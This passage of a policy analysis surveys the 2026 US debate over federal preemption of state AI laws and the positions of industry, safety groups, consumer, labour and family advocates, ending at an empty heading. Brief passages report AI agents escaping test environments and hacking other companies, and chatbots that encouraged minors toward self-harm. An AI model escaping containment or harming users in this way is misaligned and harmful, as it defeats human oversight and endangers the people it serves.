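In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a broader case against new technology laws. He describes a pattern in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then regulate it, as they did with the printing press and later with comic books. Lawmakers have to guess how the technology will develop, and a wrong guess can last. Changing a regulation is so slow and legally risky that agencies often leave outdated ones alone, a problem lawyers call ossification.

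State AI laws offer some support for this argument. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia, according to the R Street Institute. The compute thresholds in state frontier AI laws have also become outdated.

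However, a federal law that overrides the states can also lock in a mistake, and the Senate's 60-vote rule makes a federal law harder to correct than a state one. Weinberg argues that many states working in parallel will produce more ideas than a single regulator. The danger of early rules is therefore a reason to avoid detailed laws at either level, and it supports preemption only if the federal law is short, temporary or easy to revise. Supporters can point out that a16z asks for only basic disclosures, and that preemption under the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have been temporary.

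### Regulatory capture

Sacks and a16z also argue that a federal AI regulator would end up serving the biggest companies. This is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit at the public's expense. Dickinson explains that companies lobby harder than the public because a rule can matter a great deal to a few companies even when it has little effect on each member of the public. Regulators may also depend on those companies for technical knowledge.

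In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* (McCune and Perault), Collin McCune of a16z describes what could happen under licensing, which requires approval before a company releases a model. The ten biggest labs would propose their own tests, a regulator would approve those tests, and startups would be unable to compete. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

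The accusation holds only if the rules hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Rules that apply only to the largest companies would not obviously do that, although a later law could extend them to smaller ones. Kahn, a journalist at *Fortune*, accepts that large firms can comply more easily, but notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak, as when industry lobbying helped to weaken SB 53. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that labs need outside pressure to act in the public interest. Dickinson would rather rely on general laws, which apply to everyone regardless of political favour.

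### Dean Ball's alternative to a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball argues that frontier AI needs special safeguards but opposes having a central agency run them. He was then affiliated with the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre; the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank; and Fathom, an AI governance group, but he wrote the paper on his own behalf. Later that year he worked on AI policy in Trump's White House.

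Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. If they met that body's standards, the law would protect them from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or damage) when users misused their models. Companies that stayed out would keep their ordinary liability. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and the government would oversee them.

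Ball argues that a traditional agency would adapt too slowly. In 2025 he estimated that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper in a year, so many more people can soon use what only a few could afford. He also objects to thresholds based on individual models. Some thresholds were written before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and would not have covered the resulting models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A certifier would instead examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally.

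The plan would work only if developers feared lawsuits over users' misuse enough to join. Protection from these lawsuits is worth little if courts rarely hold developers responsible, but if courts would do so, the plan takes a remedy away from victims.

Certifiers might also relax their standards to attract clients. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks selling risky securities chose and paid them. Ball anticipates this and includes safeguards, with the government overseeing the certifiers. But the overseers would need enough expertise to spot lax certification, which brings back part of the problem he wanted to avoid.

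Sacks dislikes the idea of private regulators for a different reason. In August 2026 he warned that an industry self-regulatory body would be a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. He expected voluntary standards to become mandatory and to put open models, which anyone can download, at a disadvantage. He has some reason to worry, because the Obernolte–Trahan draft made private audits compulsory for large developers, whereas Ball wanted certification to be optional.

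### Would regulation help China?

Sacks says the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He argues that the country could lose its lead if it created an "FDA for AI", like the agency that approves medicines, because China would not accept the same delays.

If he is right about the lead, a three-month review before release could cut it to between three and six months. Further reviews would not necessarily shorten it again, because companies could work on the next model while waiting. But if they also had to wait before using a new model to help build its successor, the delays could add up.

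None of the three state laws requires approval before release, however, so Sacks's argument against licensing gives Congress little reason to override them. Perault argues more broadly that if a patchwork of state laws slows American developers down, their customers may turn to Chinese products such as DeepSeek's. That would happen only if compliance took substantial time or money away from building models. Kahn notes that Chinese companies face regulation too, as China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

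In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for an antitrust waiver or an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This is hard to reconcile with "every month counts", although a voluntary slowdown would leave other American companies free to continue.

### Does existing law cover the harms?

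Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can already act against many harms involving AI. The a16z roadmap therefore recommends that governments enforce existing law and fill only the gaps they find. Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs.

Existing law works best when victims can identify who harmed them, prove it in court and collect compensation. AI could make each step harder. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product for liability purposes. Constantin noted that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. An injured person there won't have to prove negligence. If Congress did the same to make liability effective, it would impose a substantial new burden on developers.

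Catastrophic harm is even harder to address through liability, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets and compensation can't bring back people who have died. Ball doesn't oppose rules on harmful uses but considers them insufficient, because dangerous new capabilities are most likely to appear first in frontier models, when society is least prepared for them.

Even so, rules on frontier developers may be hard to enforce. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that the government can regulate AI applications at home but faces structural obstacles in regulating development at the global frontier. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that developers cannot manage every risk alone and that risks in the industries using AI matter just as much.

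In addition to punishing misuse, the a16z roadmap suggests having a federal technical office test models for national security risks, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. These tests would find some dangers before anyone was hurt, but the roadmap would not require developers to act on the results.

### What would they accept in exchange for preemption?

In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, the investor Joe Lonsdale supported Ted Cruz's 2025 provision to override many state AI laws. The provision did not set a federal safety standard in their place. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued for voluntary federal guidelines and testing by CAISI instead of licensing. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wrote that AI leaders should look for solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians.

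Others would accept some federal legislation:

| Who | New duties for developers | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dickinson | Rarely any | Courts applying general law |
| Sacks | No approval requirement; open to a compromise with Congress on "one rulebook" | Product liability and market pressure |
| a16z | Basic disclosures about more powerful models | Enforcement against harmful uses, plus federal testing |
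| Ball | None unless they opt in; then a certifier's standards | Private certifiers under government oversight |

Under a16z's modest disclosure proposal, developers would state who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the inputs, outputs and languages it supports, and its terms of use. The firm argues that broader requirements could burden startups and might violate constitutional limits on compelled speech. The proposal does not cover safety plans, test results or incident reports. If Congress adopted the proposal and overrode state frontier AI laws, developers would have to disclose less about safety than they do now.

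Market-oriented think tanks also disagree about how bad the state laws are. The R Street Institute put New York's RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst state AI policies, while the Reason Foundation suggested SB 53 as a possible model.

Democratic control of Congress makes preemption without new duties less likely. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto leaves room for a light bill that addresses the main concerns. But a veto can only block new federal rules, not remove state ones, so a stalemate would leave the laws in California, New York and Illinois in force. That gives opponents of those laws a reason to compromise.

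According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, industry groups were among those opposing the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June 2026, even though it offered three years of preemption. The industry groups will probably struggle to get a better offer from the next Congress.

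## The case for binding federal safety rules

Safety groups want federal officials, rather than AI companies, to decide which safety measures frontier developers must take. They argue that companies racing to build powerful models can't be trusted to set their own standards, and that a bad enough mistake could kill many people before anyone could correct it. The groups disagree about whether a model should need approval before release and whether to accept the loss of state laws in return for a federal one. Some want a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems.

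### Who the safety groups are

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) concentrates on Congress, writing legislative proposals and endorsing bills. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic representative from Oklahoma who helped found Public First, a network that spends on elections. In June 2026, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, Roll Call reported.

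The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), brings lawmakers together with executives, engineers and national security experts. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former Capitol Hill chief of staff, according to the fund's *Action Fund Team*. The fund says it aims to preserve American leadership in AI and protect national security, goals that Republican offices can easily support.

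Encode and the Secure AI Project are better known for state bills. Both sponsored California's SB 53, according to the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Encode says it also helped pass the New York and Illinois laws and built the coalition that fought the 2025 attempt to pause state AI laws. In Washington, it claims credit for a provision in the fiscal 2025 defence act on keeping nuclear launch decisions with the president. Many others worked on the same laws, so Encode's influence is hard to tell.

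The Institute for Law & AI researches legal questions, such as how courts would read a preemption clause. Three other groups campaign more publicly. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, comments on bills in the press. The Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials, and has given over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

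These groups also support modest bills. In February 2026, ARI and the Alliance endorsed a Senate bill on AI standards and research, according to the Office of Sen. Young (2026).

### Why companies' own promises may fail

SB 53 lets a company write an undemanding safety plan. The company could also drop a promise by publishing a new plan, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The law would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a model already in use.

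Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, uses xAI as an example in *Congress Should Do Something*. The company's founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence, yet xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a brief, general plan. Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

Competition makes promises harder to keep. A company that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to rivals, while the public shares the benefit. Even careful managers may relax their standards when a competitor catches up. A binding rule reduces this pressure, at least among American companies.

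Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word. ARI notes that California has no systematic way to check and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rules that apply only at release can take effect too late, because a model may do damage while the company is still testing it or using it internally. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

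Some members of Congress from both parties now make the same argument. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

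### Why the rules should be federal

A disease engineered with AI's help would cross state borders, and so would many cyberattacks. Strict rules in one state therefore can't fully protect its residents from a model built elsewhere. Since lawsuits can't undo mass deaths, the groups also want rules that apply before harm occurs.

Bullock also argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem, the federal government will have to deal with it, because no state has enough specialists or money. An agency can't build that capacity in a few months, so in Bullock's view Congress should start before it knows how large the risks are.

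He uses Illinois's audits to show the difference. Developers pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Illinois's act doesn't explicitly let a state agency write detailed rules to prevent this. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, CAISI could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences.

The federal government also intervenes without a dedicated law. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that the government relied on powers never designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process. Companies that dislike regulation might still prefer a statute that specified in advance what could get a model blocked.

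The case for federal rules depends on a capable agency that wants to enforce them. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. CAISI's small budget is another problem. An agency with broad powers and few specialists could approve the same vague plans the groups complain about.

### ARI's plan for federal oversight

The most detailed proposal from these groups is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August. A federal regulator would set minimum standards in five areas:

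- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI that automates AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- AI that acts autonomously and escapes human control

In its safety plan, each developer would have to explain how it tests for these dangers, which results require action, and when it will notify the authorities. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is adequate. Private auditors could later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge the plan's adequacy. Developers would pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

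In an emergency, designated senior officials could immediately stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

Developers would also report quarterly on how far AI was automating their own research, and report any major change within four business days. ARI worries that automated research could advance too fast for the regulator's standards to keep up.

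The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until then, the regulator could change the technical requirements but could not accept a lower level of safety. This limit would make it harder for companies to lobby for weaker rules. But it could also keep a poor test in place if officials disagreed about whether replacing it would lower safety.

### The letter to the Senate

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senator Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on an AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who called it the only viable option before 2027. Negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring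 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They made three main demands.

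Advocates of federal regulation wanted the government to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. A duty of care might not be enough, because a company could argue that its existing practices are reasonable.

They also wanted mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models and of how companies develop them. They asked for more scrutiny before companies deploy models, including for internal use. Companies had recently promised more openness, but the signatories wrote that these commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

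Finally, they wanted a federal floor. Congress should not, they wrote, "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

They called these demands a minimum. Whistleblower protections and more safety rules for children's chatbots also deserved attention, but were not part of it.

Only about a third of the organisations that signed were AI safety groups. The others included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and government ethics, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. All of them endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The range of signatories makes it harder to dismiss the concern as that of a few specialists. But no AI company, labour union or free-market think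 tank signed, and neither did ControlAI or the Institute for Law & AI.

### Transparency, standards or licensing?

In a 2025 press release from Encode, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project praised SB 53 for making companies' safety practices more visible. A year later, both groups signed the letter demanding binding standards. They seem to treat transparency as a first step towards stricter rules. The groups differ more over who should check the companies and whether companies should need permission to release a model.

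Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon:

| Approach | Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough? | Could the company release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | Yes, if its own plan allows it |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 | A licensed private auditor | Possibly, even if the auditor objects |
| ARI's plan | The government | Not lawfully, if the safeguards fall below the federal standard |
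| Licensing | The licensing agency | Only after approval |

As Bullock notes, the Obernolte–Trahan draft is unclear about what happens if the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate.

Steinhauser supported the draft's use of private auditors, according to the Washington Examiner. ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks there is no healthy market for private audits yet.

Licensing gives the government the most control. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before an advanced model's release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes restricting or pausing a model's deployment only in "the most serious cases". The difference matters most when the agency is slow, because licensing then holds up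 safe models, while ARI's approach may leave a dangerous one in use before anyone steps in.

### Should they give up state laws?

The Obernolte–Trahan draft forced the groups to say what they would give up to get a federal law. Carson called its three-year preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". Steinhauser welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In the Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, Michael Kleinman responded to the White House's proposal by rejecting preemption "without meaningful guardrails". Steinhauser's and Kleinman's statements leave room for preemption if the federal rules are strong enough.

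Bullock is more open about wanting a deal. He considers the draft the best federal plan so far for frontier AI, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He objects mainly to a clause that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The sponsors presented the clause mainly as a way to replace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly, by looking at what a state law does in practice.

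Bullock cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on selling meat from certain pigs. The justices reasoned that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. Courts might likewise strike down a state law on children's chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks they would almost certainly strike down a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

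The draft would also block new state laws on AI development while the preemption lasted. States have passed frontier AI laws much faster than Congress, so blocking them could be a large loss if the technology becomes more dangerous. CAISI's authority would also end after three years. Congress would then have to renew the federal system or leave regulation to the states again.

Bullock would accept what he calls "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits replace state rules on those subjects. He predicts that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. But the September letter's signatories wanted states to be able to go beyond the federal rules, which one-to-one preemption would prevent on those three subjects.

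ARI offers companies a smaller concession. Complying with a federal rule would satisfy a state requirement if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. A federal examination might therefore replace Illinois's yearly audit, but a state could still ban releases that federal law allowed.

Refusing any trade also has a drawback, because federal officials would go on making case-by-case decisions, as they did with Fable. But giving up state laws might lead states to stop legislating even where they still could, because defending a law in court is expensive, as a letter to Thune published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads argued.

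Some Republicans also want states to keep their powers. When congressional leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, 280 state lawmakers from 43 states, including 103 Republicans, objected, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 state lawmakers urge opposition to AI law preemption in the NDAA*. Supporters of a light framework still want preemption. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a review of a plan by Cantwell, Londono (2026) called for a "unifying, preemptive statute". The safety groups may have to make a deal to get 60 Senate votes, although none of the three serious frontier bills under discussion in early December would override stronger state laws.

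### Slow down or stop?

ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The group doesn't support measures such as a moratorium on data centres, because it thinks they would not address the risk of extinction.

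If superintelligence could kill everyone regardless of who built it, making American labs safer would not be enough. But Congress can't impose a global ban. Other governments, including China's, would have to agree on what to prohibit and let outsiders check that they were complying.

On 3 September, the state legislators behind the frontier laws made a less drastic request, asking companies to slow down in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). According to the California State Senate, they proposed that the labs negotiate an agreement that third parties could verify and that would not replace legislation. Companies could do this sooner than Congress could pass a law, but competitors who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, and Sacks opposes giving them a waiver.

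Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, signed the September letter to the Senate even though it doesn't call for a slowdown or a ban. People who disagree about whether to build superintelligence can still agree that current developers need outside supervision.

### Are the risks speculative?

Some critics, including some opponents of SB 1047, have called catastrophic risks speculative. ARI replies that the developers themselves say their most advanced systems may pose such risks. Those warnings alone may not convince Sacks, who suspects the companies of exaggerating to win favourable rules. But ARI also cites evidence that is harder to dismiss. In 2025 several companies found people using their models in cyberattacks, and California's expert report said evidence had grown that AI could help novices with weapons of mass destruction.

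The 2026 incidents strengthen the reply because they show that AI agents can escape tests and attack real systems, though not that current models could cause a catastrophe on the scale the groups fear. That uncertainty is a stronger argument against a ban than against inspections. ARI's quarterly reports, for example, would help show whether automated research was speeding up or stalling, which would be useful even if the sceptics are right.

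### Would the rules protect big companies?

ARI's main answer to the charge of regulatory capture is to exempt small firms. Its plan would cover only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The computing threshold would leave the same gap as the state laws do, but the regulator would have to review the threshold regularly.

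A growing company would still face a new cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. If examinations cost $5 million a year, they would add 5% to a $100 million training budget but only 0.1% to a $5 billion one. The added expense could discourage some challengers, although a firm able to spend $100 million on training is not a typical startup.

The safety groups and Anthropic have disagreed over how strict the rules should be, though critics sometimes treat them as allies. AI safety advocates widely criticised Anthropic's draft bill when it leaked in October 2026, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder for the government.

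## The case made by consumer, labour, civil liberties and family groups

Many groups that press Congress to regulate AI worry less about a future catastrophe than about harm people already suffer. They point to chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves, software that unfairly rejects job applicants, and companies that train models on personal data or creative work without permission. In their view, a few large companies can release products before anyone has checked them and then pay to fight the laws that follow. Conservative family groups view the companies similarly, but they care more about protecting parents' authority and preventing sexual exploitation than about civil rights or unions.

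### What consumer, civil liberties and labour groups want

Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, campaigns mainly against corporate influence on government. Consumer Reports, which tests products, found in 2025 that four of six voice-cloning services had no effective safeguard against copying someone's voice without consent. Common Sense Media surveyed American teenagers the same year and found that 72% had used an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or character.

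These groups want injured people to be able to sue, and they worry about terms of service that send complaints to private arbitration instead. At a November 2026 Senate hearing on children's safety on the gaming platform Roblox, the law professor Myriam Gilles called a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration "a right in name only" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The day before, Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin had introduced a bill to ban advance arbitration agreements in cases where a minor was harmed online. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration was not a measure of its safety record.

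The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) focus on privacy and discrimination. In 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint for a deaf woman who said an automated video interview had unfairly kept her from getting a promotion. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by such systems. In May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

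Unions want limits on workplace surveillance, and they want a person to review any automated decision to discipline or dismiss a worker. California's legislature passed a union-backed bill on such decisions in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Actors' and writers' unions also want companies to get their members' consent and pay them before using their work. To find out whether a company has used that work, the unions need to know what its model was trained on. A California law, AB 2013, makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have suspended that law for three years, according to The Center Square's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

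In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group, traces these harms to a few companies' control over computing power, data and the means of reaching customers. Fixing one product at a time would leave these companies in control, so the institute also wants competition policy, support for workers' organising and firm bans on some uses. Safety groups might object that breaking up the leading developers could create more competitors racing to build dangerous models.

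### The conservative critics

Hawley compares AI companies with the social media companies before them. "They come in and they flood the zone with money," he told Quartz (2025). In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to let people sue companies that trained models on their personal data or copyrighted work without permission. He and Durbin proposed treating AI systems as products under liability law, much as the European Union is about to do.

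Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has worked mostly on children's online safety and on protecting performers from AI copies of their voices. Her state, home to much of the country music industry, passed a law on voice copying in 2024, so a broad federal override of state laws could take away a protection her constituents already have.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* links the campaign for preemption to the companion service Character.AI, noting that Andreessen Horowitz, which supports preemption, invested in it. The institute and several dozen child safety groups wrote to Trump to argue against blocking state laws when no federal standard exists.

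The institute might drop that objection if a federal law were strong enough, and Blackburn has drafted a federal framework of her own that would override some state laws. Some of the left-leaning groups would be harder to win over because they want states to be free to exceed any federal standard.

### Why both sides defend state laws

These groups want states to keep writing rules for AI developers, mainly because of Congress's past failures. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said Congress had failed to protect children online or consumers' data, yet the sponsors of the Obernolte–Trahan draft wanted Americans to believe it would "somehow get its act together" on AI. The ACLU and unions representing teachers and flight attendants also opposed the draft, The Center Square reported, although it would have left general laws on civil rights, privacy and employment in place.

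States have been much busier. Their legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Ambrose warns that differing state laws would make compliance harder without protecting children. The number of bills helps the groups because a company that defeats one must still fight the others.

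State attorneys general have their own reason to oppose preemption, because they enforce state consumer protection laws and can sue a company without waiting for a federal agency. They and state legislators also make the coalition bipartisan. Republicans were among the state lawmakers who objected to adding preemption to the defence bill. Many of these officials also want Congress to act. In September 2026, 23 states urged it to regulate AI, citing risks to national security and infrastructure (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026).

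Lobbying can also influence state legislatures, however. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found technology companies trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their main products. Newsom's veto and Colorado's retreat also show that a state with a Democratic governor may not go as far as the groups want.

Preemption draws opposition from both left and right because one broad clause could remove state laws that each side values. A union that wants rules on automated firing and a church group that wants children kept away from sexual chatbots can both oppose it without agreeing on anything else. They also need each other in the Senate, where neither party's allies can usually reach 60 votes alone.

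### Where left and right disagree

Civil rights groups want companies to test whether an AI system treats people differently by race, sex or disability, even if nobody intended it to. Many conservatives think such rules would push developers to build political views into their models. Trump made that complaint about Colorado's original law in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, and Blackburn wants conservatives to be protected from bias.

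Unions want the right to bargain over how employers introduce AI, a right most Republicans don't support. Hawley, a partial exception, introduced a bill with Democratic co-sponsors in 2025 to help newly formed unions get a first contract sooner.

The dispute over speech and privacy divides people who otherwise agree that chatbots can harm children. To keep minors out, a service has to make adults prove their age too. Family groups mostly accept this requirement. Civil liberties groups worry that people will lose their anonymity and that companies will block lawful conversations to avoid fines. They don't necessarily prefer to rely on parents instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a rival bill that relies on family accounts (Mullin 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

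### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, best shows how the coalition works. It followed a September 2025 Senate hearing at which parents described what had happened to their children. According to the National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026), three of the families had sons who harmed themselves or died by suicide after using chatbots from OpenAI or Character.AI.

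Hawley introduced the bill that October. It eventually had seven Republican and thirteen Democratic sponsors, including Blackburn, Blumenthal and Durbin. In *Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), Hawley's office listed the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN and the National Parents Union alongside the Family Research Council and Concerned Women for America, two Christian conservative groups. The child advocacy group Fairplay was slightly more reserved, saying in its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025) that it was "encouraged" and looked forward to working with the sponsors.

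Attorneys general from 33 states then signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill. In late April 2026, bereaved parents wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Some of the parents watched the Judiciary Committee approve the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April, despite what Hawley described to Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

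The committee narrowed the bill considerably but raised the fines, as the two texts in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025) show:

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As the committee reported it, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must verify their age | Users of almost any general chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | Also credit card, device or app store records based on ID |
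| Offence involving self-harm | Offering a chatbot that encourages or promotes suicide, whatever the user's age | Offering one that solicits, induces or coerces minors to do it |
| Maximum criminal fine | $100,000 per offence | $250,000 per offence |

In both versions, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it.

The new definition of a companion clearly covers a chatbot that keeps up the character of a devoted boyfriend and excludes a program that answers only algebra questions. General assistants are a harder case, because one might count if it simulates an emotional interaction while a teenager confides in it. Excluding such assistants would leave out some of the products that the parents blamed for their sons' deaths, but including them could mean age checks for millions of adults.

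Critics therefore continued to oppose the GUARD Act. Techdirt's *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026) argues that the higher fines give companies, including small ones, a reason to restrict access too much. NetChoice, a technology industry association, objects that the periodic age checks the bill requires would give hackers more chances to steal identity data, although the bill also requires companies to limit and protect the data they collect. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* adds that AI companions can help some minors and that the ban leaves parents no say.

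The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026, and Bill Sponsor lists no later version. The House has a bipartisan companion bill. Both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

Rival bills have made that harder. In April, Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require family accounts instead of a ban. The HSA Coalition, which supports the bill, conceded that this safeguard "still rests on the vigilance of parents and family", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support Chatbot* (2026). In June the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that many senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). Cruz's committee responded in August with four bills of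 its own, some on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Lawmakers still had no agreement in October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

A different Hawley–Durbin bill may have a better chance this year. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. By mid-November it was in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, Mollenkamp reported. The coalition can win a committee vote, but it hasn't yet got the House and Senate to agree on how to protect children from chatbots.

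### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

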